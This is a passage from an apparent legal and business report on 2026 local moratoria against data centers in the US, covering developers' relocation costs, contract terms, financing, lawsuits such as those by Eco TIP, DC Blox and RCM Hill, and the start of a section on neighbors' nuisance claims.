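DC Blox, the company that scaled down its Henrico County project in Virginia, took a bigger risk in Nashville. In July it bought land next to the city's zoo for $23 million, apparently during a six-month pause on data center permits. City leaders were considering ways to stop the project, including forcing a sale of the land through eminent domain. In late July the Metro Council approved new zoning rules that do not allow a data center on the site, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026).

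DC Blox sued over the moratorium, and a federal court largely dismissed the case in October, according to Akers in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. The moratorium expired on December 1 with the dispute still open. That same week, the zoning board ruled that the company had no vested rights and must comply with the new rules, The Nashville Focal reported. DC Blox can appeal, but for now it owns a $23 million site where it can't build its data center. Winning the lawsuit might not have helped much, because the permanent rules had become the bigger obstacle.

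A lawsuit can also work quickly. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium after a developer sued in May. Before suing, a developer can take its legal argument to the government's own attorney, which costs much less. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid less than two months after the county board approved it. The board could then consider Hut 8's applications for a $5 billion data center as soon as August, according to *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026).

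### Moving to a place that may pause next

A developer can move its project away from officials who may never approve it, as Tract did in Arizona. But it then has to pay for new land and engineering, and may lose its place in a utility's queue. People in a neighboring community may also have followed the original dispute and may oppose the project too.

Google revealed in March that it was behind a data center proposal in Hermantown, Minnesota, a city of about 10,000 that borders Duluth, according to MPR News' *Tech giant Google is behind controversial data center proposal in Hermantown* (2026). While the $2 billion project was still under consideration, nearby Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year data center moratorium. Superior's zoning did not define small or large data centers, according to In Business Madison's *Superior is latest Wisconsin city to pass data center moratorium*. If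 Hermantown had refused the project, the moratorium would have prevented Google from turning to Superior instead.

Other communities have paused data centers for similar reasons. Cache County, Utah, did so after the investor Kevin O'Leary proposed one in a neighboring county (Marchant, 2026, *As data centers weigh on Utahns' minds, another county has hit pause*). Merrillville, Indiana, heard from four developers before adopting a pause that runs until May 31, 2027. Its council president said the town could use the time to observe a large campus under construction in neighboring Hobart (Town of Merrillville, *Data Centers* page).

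Even the search for a new site can lead to a pause. Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which had helped start a data center project in Port Washington, Wisconsin, made offers to landowners in the towns of Two Creeks, Two Rivers and Mishicot. All three towns then asked Manitowoc County for a one-year moratorium, according to In Business Madison's *Northeast Wisconsin towns approve resolutions calling for data center moratorium*. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* describes how Cloverleaf's plans in the Edwardsville area of Illinois stalled before it had filed any application. Cloverleaf was looking for more sites, not relocating because of a moratorium, but a developer that relocates has to make the same surveys and land offers, and residents will notice them.

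A developer in Maryland could have moved to a new county twice and still faced a moratorium. Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium in July, the longest in the state at the time (Spotlight PA, 2026). By early August, neighboring Montgomery County had approved an 18-month pause on data centers of 25 MW or more (S&P Global, 2026). Anne Arundel, which also borders Prince George's, followed in September. A developer who left Prince George's for Anne Arundel in July would have had less than three months to get a project approved there.

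Most American communities still have no moratorium, so a developer may do better to look in a different region than in the next county. Changing states brings its own risks. McGuireWoods notes that Arizona, Illinois and Ohio have frozen tax incentives for data centers, and that Pennsylvania now requires local consent before it issues state permits. A developer who leaves New York for Texas could face a similar delay because of Texas's freezes on grid connections and environmental permits.

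### A worked example of waiting and moving

In an invented example, a developer faces a 12-month moratorium with an even chance of a six-month extension. The expected wait is 12 months plus half of six, or 15 months. Holding the site costs $400,000 a month, so waiting costs an expected $6 million. Moving costs $9 million in all and takes 10 months.

The developer also loses D million dollars of income for each month of delay. In millions of dollars, waiting costs 6 + 15D and moving costs 9 + 10D. Moving costs $3 million more at the start but shortens the delay by five months, so it is cheaper if the developer loses more than $600,000 a month ($3 million divided by five).

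| Income lost per month | Cost of waiting | Cost of moving |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6 million | $9 million |
| $300,000 | $10.5 million | $12 million |
| $600,000 | $15 million | $15 million |
| $1 million | $21 million | $19 million |
| $2 million | $36 million | $29 million |

For a 100 MW data center, $600,000 a month is $6 per kilowatt, a small fraction of typical rents. A developer with a signed tenant will therefore usually be well above the threshold, but one without a tenant may have little income to lose. New space is also easy to fill. Vacancy in the main US markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 even though supply grew by a third, according to Facilities Dive, citing the property firm CBRE.

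The result changes if the new community might also adopt a pause. A one-in-four chance of a 12-month pause there, with the same holding costs, would add an expected three months and $1.2 million to the move, raising its cost to 10.2 + 13D. Moving would then be cheaper only if the developer loses more than $2.1 million a month, three and a half times the original threshold.

The calculation also leaves out the chance of refusal at either site. If the project is worth $200 million to the developer, a 5-percentage-point better chance of approval makes a site worth an extra $10 million, more than the difference between the two options in every row of the table. The comparison is also biased against moving if the 10 months for moving include local review but the 15 months for waiting do not. A developer could also keep its option on the first site while testing a second, which costs more at first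 but avoids relying on one community.

### Who pays for the delay

Contracts signed before a moratorium largely determine who pays for it. The main terms work as follows.

| Term | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Option extension | Developer pays to keep the right to buy land for longer | Last extension ends before the pause does |
| Condition on approvals | Developer need not buy or build until it has specified permits | Permit is issued but a neighbor can still appeal it |
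| Force majeure | Excuses a party when an extraordinary event prevents performance | Clause does not cover moratoria |
| Material adverse change | Lets a buyer or lender withdraw if circumstances become much worse | Parties disagree about whether a temporary pause is serious enough |
| Termination date | Ends the deal, or lets a party leave, if the project is not ready by then | Tenant leaves just as approval becomes possible |

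Taking an option on land instead of buying it limits a developer's loss if a moratorium stops the project. RCM Hill, the developer that sued Hill County, said it had spent nearly $1 million on its project, including contractual rights to buy more than 800 acres at an average of $100,000 an acre. Buying the land would have cost over $80 million, according to the figures in Kilpatrick Townsend's *The Unique Schedule Risk of Government Action in Data Center Construction*. RCM Hill had therefore risked little more than 1% of the land's price when the moratorium began. By contrast, DC Blox had paid the full price of its Nashville site.

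Landowners risk holding their land for a developer who then backs out. In East Texas, Diode dropped a proposed data center near Cedar Creek Lake, and the landowners were still looking for a way to sell or use the property, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). *Beyond Price Per Acre*, a guide for Florida landowners from the law firm Lowndes, suggests that sellers charge for extensions, make deposits nonrefundable in stages, and set a final date. It also recommends requiring the buyer to meet milestones, so that a developer can't tie up the land without doing work.

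Buyers want more time and easier exits. Levenfeld Pearlstein's *Data Center Real Estate Development in a Fragmented Regulatory Environment* (2026) recommends 90 to 180 days to investigate a site, instead of the usual 30 to 60, and a right to terminate if the law changes materially. A one-year moratorium would outlast even 180 days, so the buyer also needs extensions. Torys' *Stuck in development* (2026) says that aggressive buyers may ask for a material adverse effect clause tied to something like New York's moratorium. If both sides agree on how long a pause must last before the buyer can leave, they are less likely to litigate what "material" means.

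Approval conditions also need precise wording. Ballard Spahr (2025) advises developers not to start site work until their approvals are final and no one can appeal them. A lender may want the same condition, but a tenant in a hurry may not want to wait for the appeal period to end.

### Why a moratorium may not count as force majeure

Whether force majeure excuses a party depends on the contract's wording and governing law. New York courts generally excuse a party only if the clause specifically includes the event that prevented performance, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026). They read a catch-all phrase as covering only events similar to those listed. A clause listing war, floods and epidemics may therefore not cover a zoning moratorium, though one that includes "government restrictions" gives a developer a better argument. Delaware courts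 are more willing to enforce broad catch-all language between sophisticated companies.

A foreseeable event is harder to use as an excuse, because a party that knew about the risk could have bargained over it or charged for it. Some courts require the event to have been unforeseeable even if the contract doesn't mention foreseeability. Quinn Emanuel lists community opposition and permitting delays among the risks that are hard to call unforeseeable. Foreseeability depends heavily on when the contract was signed. A company that signed in July 2026, after the surge in local moratoria, would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen one.

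The company must also show that the moratorium caused its failure. A pause on new applications does not stop a contractor who already has every permit, and a project that was months behind might have missed its deadline anyway.

Parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming moratoria in the force majeure clause and stating that it covers even foreseeable ones. They should also check the exclusions, since Kilpatrick Townsend warns that these clauses commonly exclude delays in government approvals. A force majeure clause usually gives a contractor more time but no money. A separate change-in-law clause can provide both, as long as the two clauses do not conflict. The contract should also cover what happens if a developer stops work because a moratorium bill is pending and the bill then fails.

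Lawyers' advice on who should bear the cost depends on whom they advise. Kilpatrick Townsend wrote its alert for contractors. Viktor Pregel, a construction attorney interviewed by Construction Dive, wants project owners to reimburse contractors for continuing costs such as crane rentals and site security. An owner's lawyer would resist that, or at least ask for a cap. Both sides have reason to agree early on who pays. Mark Carter, another attorney in the article, thinks the biggest risk to contractors is a delay long enough to make their prices and schedules obsolete, rather than cancellation.

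Relief under one contract does not automatically apply under the others. If a moratorium stops work for six months, the contractor may get six more months to finish, but the developer may still owe the tenant a completed building on the original date. If the tenant leaves, the developer may also breach its loan. Quinn Emanuel recommends comparing the force majeure terms in the construction contract, lease, loan and insurance policies before signing any of them. K&L Gates' *People vs. Machines* (2026) warns that standard force majeure and material adverse change clauses may not suit these projects.

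### What lenders and insurers now look for

Lenders have begun to treat local opposition as a financial risk. Ammad Waheed, a real estate lawyer in Houston, calls it "a credit risk" in *Data Center Backlash Fogs Finance Picture For New Projects* (Goldberg 2026). Lawyers told Goldberg that local approvals had become the top project risk. A couple of years earlier, lenders had mainly asked whether the developer controlled the site and could get enough power.

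Banks are also leaning toward states that welcome data centers, according to *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (Reuters, in Idaho Business Review, 2026). Karen Fang of Bank of America said she looks for permits, approvals and support from people living nearby. Some loans include such conditions. The developer CyrusOne can use part of its $9.7 billion credit facility for new construction only when all permits and leases are in place.

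Some banks are still involved in contested projects. Bank of America is a financial adviser to Related Digital on the Saline Township data center. A banker at a foreign lender said investors were becoming comfortable with pricing the risk of cancellation because they expected demand for computing to stay high. A Reuters source said QTS never sought bank financing for Digital Gateway, the largest project in the original $64 billion estimate. The developers may therefore have lost a great deal of money when it was terminated, with very little loss to banks.

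Insurance is unlikely to cover the cost of a moratorium. Developers can buy delay in start-up cover, which replaces income when a project opens late, but it usually pays only if insured physical damage caused the delay. A Law360 article (2026) advises policyholders to check whether their policies cover or exclude losses from regulatory changes. Insurers also limit how much delay cover they will sell, and a third to half of the value of large projects falls outside traditional insurance, according to ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*. There is much less evidence that insurers have changed where developers build than there is for lenders.

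Developers now need to investigate local politics before committing to a site. Torys warns that a standard zoning report can't keep up with rule changes or show whether a moratorium is coming. Levenfeld Pearlstein tells buyers to look for informal moratoria as well, which a search of local ordinances would miss. Oklahoma City's council passed an emergency moratorium on April 21, and Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* uses it to argue that developers should check the status of their approvals at the start.

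The law firm Torys considers letters from Texas utilities agreeing to serve a site "effectively worthless" until the state finishes its grid audit. Some developers are considering building their own power generation, partly to ease residents' concerns about electricity. But a power plant needs its own permits and can attract new opponents, as Project Jupiter's developer found in New Mexico.

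## Suing a local government over a moratorium

A developer that sues over a moratorium usually makes several claims at once because they lead to different remedies. If the developer proves that officials exceeded their powers, a court can void the moratorium but seldom awards money. A takings claim argues that the government took property, or restricted its use so severely that it owes the owner compensation. It can bring money but not permission to build. A vested rights claim is often the most useful to a developer because it can let the project proceed even if the moratorium is valid for everyone else.

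| Claim | What the developer must prove | Usual defense | What it can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra vires | State law gave officials no such power, or they skipped a required step | General powers over zoning, health and safety include a power to pause | Moratorium is void |
| Vested rights | It reached the stage that state law requires before the rules changed | It had no valid permit, or did not spend money in reliance on one | Project continues under the old rules |
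| Permit choice | It filed a qualifying application before the rules changed | Application was incomplete or of the wrong kind | Review under the old rules |
| Taking | The pause destroyed too much of the property's value or use | The pause is temporary and the land keeps most of its value | Compensation |
| Due process | Officials interfered with a property right arbitrarily or without fair procedure | Developer had only a hope of approval | Court order, damages or both |
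| Equal protection | Officials treated it worse than a similar applicant for no rational reason | The applicants differed in a relevant way | Court order, damages or both |

Developers can bring the last three claims in federal court under section 1983, a civil rights statute. A companion statute lets the winner recover legal fees. But the property right those claims depend on usually comes from state law, so a developer with a weak case under its state's zoning law often has a weak constitutional case too.

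### Whether officials had the power to pause

In its lawsuit against Hill County, Texas, RCM Hill first claimed that the county had acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers. Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning authority. RCM Hill argued that they also have no inherent police power and can act only where a statute or the state constitution allows it, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). The firm thought this was probably the best argument against any Texas county that tries to halt development.

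RCM Hill sued on May 27, 2026, for $100 million. Its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) accuses the three officials who voted for the moratorium of violating their oaths of office. One was Shane Brassell, the county judge, who in Texas leads the county's governing board. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit* reports that the county's own attorney, David Holmes, had already questioned at the May meeting whether the moratorium was legal.

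The commissioners repealed the moratorium unanimously on June 4, eight days after RCM Hill sued. They adopted a checklist that requires developers to disclose a project's effects on infrastructure, traffic and resources. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Brassell still considered the moratorium a success and thought the checklist was on firmer legal ground. WilmerHale reports that RCM Hill later dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, 0.1% of what it had asked for.

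No judge decided whether a Texas county can pause data centers. K&L Gates says in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that the repeal appears to validate the argument that counties lack this power. That is a reasonable guess, but a rural county facing a $100 million claim might give up a defensible position just to avoid the legal bills. The firm also notes that the county's authority to impose the checklist is uncertain, so a developer that dislikes the new process could sue again.

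Other governments can impose a moratorium, but only under certain conditions. The developer of what would be California's largest data center is challenging a moratorium that Imperial County adopted as an emergency interim ordinance. California law requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare for such an ordinance, and the developer argues that community opposition doesn't qualify. At a hearing on July 28, the court pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm behind its moratorium, according to WilmerHale. This suggests that the judge saw a gap in the county's case, although judges often press a side that later wins.

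In Tennessee, the company ExoticRidge is suing Hawkins County over a ban. The Beacon Center, whose lawyers represent the company, says the ban amounted to a zoning ordinance and the county did not give the notice state zoning law requires. The argument closely resembles the one that defeated Ellington Township's wind moratorium in Michigan.

The possibility of a lawsuit can also stop a moratorium before it starts. Commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected one in the fall of 2026 after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

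### North Carolina's checklist for a valid moratorium

North Carolina has a statute for moratoria, which makes a lawsuit there more predictable than one in Michigan. A county must adopt four written statements with its moratorium:

- the problem it is addressing, the alternatives it considered, and why they were inadequate
- the approvals it is pausing, and how the pause will help
- the end date, and why the county needs that long
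- the work it will do during the pause, with a schedule

If a developer sues, the county has to show that it followed the required procedure. In most states, the challenger has the burden of proof.

Eco TIP West, which plans a 750 MW data center with cryptocurrency mining in Chatham County, based much of its lawsuit on this statute. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 23, makes nine claims. It presents only the company's side, and some of its allegations about private meetings are made on "information and belief", meaning that the company suspects these things happened but did not witness them.

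The complaint is most convincing on alternatives to the moratorium. The statute requires a county to describe the alternatives and explain why they would not work, but Chatham's ordinance says only that the county looked at alternatives and found none. A planner could have met the requirement in a page. For example, the county could have explained why it did not require case-by-case review of data centers while it wrote new standards.

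Another of Eco TIP's arguments looks much weaker. The company says the county mistakenly paused the "approval of new zoning regulation" instead of development approvals. But in the ordinance, those words describe when the pause ends. The moratorium will expire by February 11, 2027, "or on approval of new zoning regulation". Another section makes all development approvals subject to the moratorium.

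The two sides also disagree about the length of the moratorium. The county manager first suggested six to eight months, and the commissioners settled on a year. Staff then presented a schedule of 10 to 12 months, with four months to study the issue and six to eight to amend the ordinance. Eco TIP says the county could finish the amendment in under 90 days, which would cut the total to about seven months. A judge could accept the schedule as cautious planning or ask why the commissioners chose a year before seeing it.

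Eco TIP's down-zoning claim could still matter after the moratorium ends. North Carolina bars local governments from beginning or enforcing a zoning change that reduces the permitted uses of land unless the affected owners consent in writing. Eco TIP argues that the moratorium was the first step toward removing data centers from the uses allowed by right on its site. If a court agreed, the county would also have trouble applying stricter permanent rules to the site. Developers in many other states have no comparable protection.

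### Vested rights and permit choice in Chatham County

Eco TIP also argued that its project was exempt even if the moratorium was valid. In September 2025, the utility Duke Energy asked Eco TIP for proof that the site's zoning allowed a data center. On October 29, Eco TIP's lawyer told the county that the company would lose its place in the queue for power unless it had a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. The county issued an "official zoning interpretation" the same day. The next day, the planning director confirmed that data processing was allowed by right on the land because public water and sewer were available.

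Eco TIP calls this letter a zoning permit, and state law lists zoning permits among the approvals that can give a developer vested rights. The company says those rights took effect immediately and did not depend on it spending any money. The county could answer that the letter explained what the zoning allowed but did not authorize construction. It helps Eco TIP that the letter has a permit number and that nobody appealed it within 30 days.

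North Carolina also exempts a development from a moratorium if its owner has already spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid approval, unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety. Eco TIP submitted invoices for $11,313,768. Besides the zoning letter, it listed 21 local and state approvals for work such as demolition, grading, stormwater ponds and water lines.

However, all 21 approvals date from 2022 and 2023, and Duke did not finish its study of the data center's power needs until January 2025, so the county could argue that much of the money went toward preparing an industrial site that any manufacturer could have used. Eco TIP says the work was for the data center from the start. A developer can avoid this dispute by naming the intended use on its early permit applications and contracts.

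North Carolina's permit choice rule is a separate protection that lets an applicant choose which version of a rule applies if it changes between the application and the decision. Eco TIP filed its site plan at 3:09 p.m. on February 11, shortly before the commissioners adopted the moratorium. County staff had told the company to send the plan to an advisory commission, but Eco TIP says the commission could neither deny the plan nor require changes. Although the company followed the staff's instructions, a review that could not end in a denial seems unlikely to count as a permit decision.

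Even a valid application might not let a developer proceed at once. Under the moratorium statute, permit choice applies "when permit processing resumes", which could mean that an applicant must wait for the moratorium to end but then gets the old rules. Eco TIP argues that the permit choice statute lets it continue immediately. Having to wait could delay a developer by a year, although the old rules would still be valuable.

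Chatham County says it needed time to study data centers' effects on infrastructure, water and energy before allowing any projects. At the January meeting, the county manager told commissioners that no active projects would be affected. Eco TIP argues that the manager already knew about its data center, because the company had called him about the zoning letter. The manager may have meant that no application was pending, but his statement gave Eco TIP evidence that the commissioners had not considered its rights.

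A state judge has since ruled for the developer. Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* reports an exemption for the company in its headline but a rejection of the moratorium in its summary. An exemption would free only Eco TIP's project, while voiding the moratorium would reopen the whole county to applications. Another developer would need to check the judge's order before relying on it.

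In late October, Chatham County leaders joined environmental activists in calling for a statewide moratorium, and organizers said Chatham was the sixth county in the state to do so (Taylor (2026), in *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). Eco TIP could not challenge a statewide moratorium in the same way, because the legislature can change its own limits on moratoria. The company would have to rely more on constitutional claims.

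### Why Nashville's zoning board found no vested right

DC Blox lost before the zoning board in Nashville even though an official supported it. Zoning administrator Joel Hargis had discussed the project with the company in March and classified it as an office. After receiving floor plans on July 17, he reclassified it as a warehouse because most of the building would store computers. The existing zoning allowed both uses. Four days later, the council unanimously approved a pause until December 1, along with strict permanent rules, according to Nashville Scene.

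Hargis concluded that Tennessee law required him to use the old rules because DC Blox had applied before they changed. Council member Courtney Johnston and the zoo next door challenged his decision (Elliott (2026), in *Zoo-Area Data Center Faces Setback*). At the December 3 hearing, Hargis said he loved the new ordinance but felt bound by the law.

The zoo's representative, Bill Herbert, argued that rights vest only when the city issues a building permit, which DC Blox did not have. He also said the city had rejected the company's site plan in June. The company's lawyer replied that DC Blox was claiming a vested right to a use, and that such a right did not require a building permit. The board sided with the zoo, although its chair called the state law "weirdly written", according to The Nashville Focal. That remark gives DC Blox some reason to appeal to the county's chancery court.

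The lawsuit had described the company's position more favorably, saying that DC Blox secured the necessary permits before the rules changed, according to Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*. Developers and cities often use "permit" to mean different things, and a company's vested rights can depend on which kind it has. Chatham's letter stated that data processing was allowed on the site, while Nashville's administrator had approved an office and then a warehouse. He wrote that under the new rules he would have called the same building a data center.

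### When a moratorium becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use. A rule that leaves the owner in possession of the land can also count as a taking if it goes too far. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that, with narrow exceptions, a regulation is automatically a taking if it removes all economically beneficial use of land. Landowners then argued that a moratorium does this for as long as it lasts.

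In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the agency had stopped almost all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. The owners argued that they were owed compensation for that period without having to prove how much each had lost. The court rejected their argument.

The justices ruled 6–3 that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. They reasoned that courts must consider the whole property, including its future use, and that land no one can build on for 32 months still has value because the owner can build later. They also worried that an automatic rule would make ordinary permit delays too expensive for governments or push officials into hasty planning. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, comparing a temporary ban on all use to the government taking a lease on the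 land, for which it would have to pay.

An owner can still win a takings claim against a moratorium after *Tahoe-Sierra*. Under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the economic effect on the owner, how far the rule interferes with reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. The court in *Tahoe-Sierra* also said that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", which helps explain why lawyers so often recommend 12 months or less.

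A short moratorium usually has a modest economic effect. If a hypothetical site is worth $10 million when its owner can build at once, and investors expect an 8% annual return, a one-year delay reduces its present value to about $9.26 million ($10 million divided by 1.08), a loss of 7.4%. In 1926, the Supreme Court upheld a zoning ordinance that an owner said had cut the value of its land by about 75%, so a court is unlikely to order compensation for a 7.4% loss.

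A data center developer may lose much more than the example suggests, because it can lose a tenant or its place in a utility's queue. At Lake Tahoe, owners typically held a lot for 25 years before building a house, so a 32-month wait was relatively short. A developer with power available in 2028 can argue more convincingly that a year's delay destroys the opportunity. But courts measure the effect on the property, and industrial land may still be valuable for warehouses or factories.

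The second factor depends partly on when the developer bought its land. A developer that bought after receiving written confirmation of its zoning has a reasonable expectation of building. That expectation is harder to claim for DC Blox, which bought its site when city leaders were already trying to stop the project. RCM Hill had contractual rights to buy land, so it would also have had to show how much value those rights had lost. On the third factor, a general pause to write rules favors the government, while evidence that officials singled out one company favors the developer.

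RCM Hill claimed an automatic taking or, in the alternative, a *Penn Central* taking. The first claim conflicted directly with *Tahoe-Sierra*. The moratorium was supposed to last at most a year, and the county repealed it after about two weeks, according to The Texas Tribune, or about a month, according to K&L Gates. The company had spent nearly $1 million and asked for $100 million, more than the price of the land it wanted to buy. A demand that large puts pressure on a county's budget but is weak evidence of what a court would have awarded.

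A repeal doesn't automatically end a takings claim. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that if a regulation has taken property, the government must pay for the period when it was in effect. Hill County's quick repeal therefore limited its possible liability and ended the dispute over its powers. A county that defends a doubtful moratorium for a year risks greater liability.

K&L Gates recommends that buyers and sellers state in their contract who owns any claim for compensation, since the landowner and the company holding an option may both say they suffered the loss. The firm also suggests that foreign investors check whether a treaty protects their investment. They need to arrange that protection before a dispute is foreseeable, so it may already be too late for projects in places debating a moratorium.

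### Due process and equal protection

To bring a due process claim, a developer must first have a property right. A permit that officials were required to issue may create one, but an application they were free to refuse usually doesn't. The developer must then show that officials acted unfairly or arbitrarily. The Constitution generally doesn't require a separate hearing for each owner when a rule applies to everyone, so a complaint about a rushed vote often has a better chance under a state's notice or open meetings law.

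Eco TIP bases its due process claim on rights it says had already vested. It alleges that commissioners met privately with opponents and kept the company uninformed to stop its project. It seeks more than $25,000 in damages, a standard minimum for complaints in the state's superior courts, and leaves the actual amount to be decided at trial.

DC Blox sued Nashville on August 11, calling the moratorium a "targeted attack". In October a federal judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the company could correct its claims and refile them. According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, the judge found the complaint inconsistent about what kind of property interest the company had. The ruling concerned how DC Blox presented its case and did not uphold the moratorium.

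Accounts differ on how much of the lawsuit failed. Akers says the court largely dismissed it. Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, says the judge dismissed three of nine claims and gave the company 21 days to explain them better. Byrom's article is a short item on a music station's website, so Akers is probably more reliable. The judge also refused to suspend the moratorium while the case continued. Another federal hearing was due on December 1, the day the moratorium expired.

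DC Blox bases its equal protection claim on an allegation that Nashville treated another pending data center application differently, according to Techstrong IT. The Supreme Court has allowed a single owner to bring such a claim since 2000, but the owner must find a truly similar applicant and show that the government had no rational reason for the difference. Nashville has an obvious reason to offer, because the DC Blox site is beside a zoo. Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the company also accuses the city of acting hastily once news of its plans came out. Haste may suggest that officials were targeting the project, but it is not enough by itself to prove the claim.

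ExoticRidge makes a broader comparison in Hawkins County, arguing that other industries that harm the public more remain unregulated. That argument will be hard to win because courts usually let lawmakers regulate one industry at a time. WilmerHale expects developers to try other federal theories, including claims that moratoria violate the Federal Power Act or the limits on burdening interstate commerce. These claims may work better against state moratoria than against a township's, since a state can affect a much larger share of the power market.

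### New Jersey's bans and reversals

The New Jersey cases concern refusals and permanent rules, so local governments cannot argue in their defense that a pause is only temporary. Hexa Builders sued Monroe Township, in southern New Jersey, on June 5 after officials denied its application for a million-square-foot data center and a warehouse. Hexa filed in state court, but by August the case was before a federal judge, Edward Kiel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hexa's side wanted the state courts to rule on the land use claims first and acknowledged that its constitutional claims would be weaker if the township had not violated land use law.

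Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*, a law firm's marketing article, describes a $300 million lawsuit against Monroe Township by a Princeton-based developer. The township had amended its redevelopment plan after neighbors warned that approved warehouses could become an AI data center. The developer may not be Hexa, because New Jersey has more than one Monroe Township and the facts differ from those of Hexa's denied application. The firm also reports that a developer asked a state court to overturn Andover Township's outright ban so it could build on a former airport.

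A developer challenging a denial may have to show that the officials' reasons were inadequate, and a developer that wins may only get another review. Developers in Hood County, Texas, tried to avoid further review by asking a court for automatic approval of two data centers. A judge dismissed their lawsuit in July, and the county could continue reviewing the projects (Rivas Valenzuela (2026), in *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

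### Prologis and the voters of Trenton

Prologis' lawsuit against Trenton, Ohio, tests whether voters can stop a project their city has already approved. The company sued on November 12 over the new 25 MW limit. Its 250 MW project already had permits and was under construction when residents voted. The limit bans larger data centers rather than pausing them, so Trenton cannot rely on *Tahoe-Sierra* the way a city with a one-year pause could.

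Vested rights look like Prologis' best protection. Ohio protects applicants earlier in the process than Michigan does. In *Gibson v. City of Oberlin* (1960), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a city could not use a later zoning ordinance to refuse a building permit to someone who had applied under the old one and met its requirements. Prologis has done much more than apply, but a dispute could still arise over planned buildings that do not yet have permits.

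Prologis would have more trouble arguing that voters should not make zoning decisions. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), another Ohio case, the US Supreme Court allowed a city to require a referendum on zoning changes, but said an owner could still challenge the result as arbitrary. A takings claim would also face the objection that Prologis could use the land for smaller data centers or something else, although the cost of a half-built 250 MW project would be strong evidence of economic harm.

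Local charters can also limit what goes on a ballot. In June a Maryland judge ruled that Frederick County voters could not hold a referendum on a data center zone because, under the county's charter, the ordinance was not a law subject to referendum (Berg, 2026, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). Trenton's voters amended the charter itself, so the Maryland ruling does little to help Prologis. No ruling in the Trenton case had been reported by early December.

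### The facts that have helped each side

Eco TIP won the clearest ruling for a developer in these cases, but its facts were unusually strong. It had written confirmation of its zoning, many earlier approvals and more than $11 million in invoices, and a statute exempts projects with that kind of spending. A developer with only a land option and a rough plan would probably not get the same result. RCM Hill had spent far less, but it benefited from Texas counties' limited powers and the county attorney's public doubts.

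Governments have done better in these lawsuits when developers could not identify a clear property right or an issued building permit. Nashville also finished its permanent rules early, so defeating the moratorium alone would not have solved DC Blox's problem. A local government can reduce its risk by listing pending projects before it votes, deciding which ones state law exempts, and explaining those decisions in writing. This may disappoint residents who want to stop a particular project, but ignoring an exemption can lead to a lawsuit over the whole moratorium.

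Legal fees can also influence whether a government fights a lawsuit. North Carolina courts must award them to the challenger if a local government violated the permit choice law or an unambiguous limit on its authority. Taxpayers would fund that award, but developers must pay their own lawyers until the case ends.

The table shows the latest reported result in each case.

| Place | What the developer sought | Latest result | Type of result |
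|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham County, North Carolina | Exemption, an order voiding the moratorium, and damages | State judge exempted the developer | Court ruling for the developer |
| Hill County, Texas | $100 million and an end to the moratorium | County repealed it and paid $100,000 in legal fees | Repeal and settlement |
| Nashville, federal court | Order against the moratorium | Dismissed without prejudice; another hearing due December 1 | Court ruling for the city, mainly on how the claims were presented |
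| Nashville, zoning board | Review under the old rules | Board found no vested right on December 3 | Administrative ruling against the developer; appeal possible |
| Imperial County, California | End to the moratorium | Court questioned the county on July 28 | No ruling reported |
| Monroe Township, New Jersey (Hexa) | Reversal of a denial | Before a federal judge in August | No ruling reported |
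| Andover Township, New Jersey | End to an outright ban | Pending in state court | No ruling reported |
| Trenton, Ohio | Relief from the 25 MW limit | Filed November 12 | No ruling reported |

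## Preparing for nuisance claims by neighbors

Neighbors can still sue a developer that gets through a moratorium and wins every approval. They usually sue for nuisance, mostly because of noise, and ask for money, quieter equipment or a shutdown. Most of these suits concern data centers that are already running, but some of the best evidence for either side has to be collected before construction starts.

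### What neighbors have to prove

A neighbor who sues for private nuisance must show that the defendant substantially and unreasonably interfered with the neighbor's use of their own property. Courts ask how the interference would affect an ordinary person, which rules out minor annoyances and complaints that only an unusually sensitive person would make. To decide whether the interference is unreasonable, they generally weigh the harm against the usefulness of the defendant's activity. They also consider the character of the neighborhood and how easily the defendant could have avoided the problem.

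Emma Dietz is an associate at Weitz & Luxenberg, a firm that represents residents in several of these cases. She told Murph (2026, *Data Center Boom*) that a typical claim is about noise and vibration at all hours that stop people from using their yards, opening their windows, working from home or sleeping.

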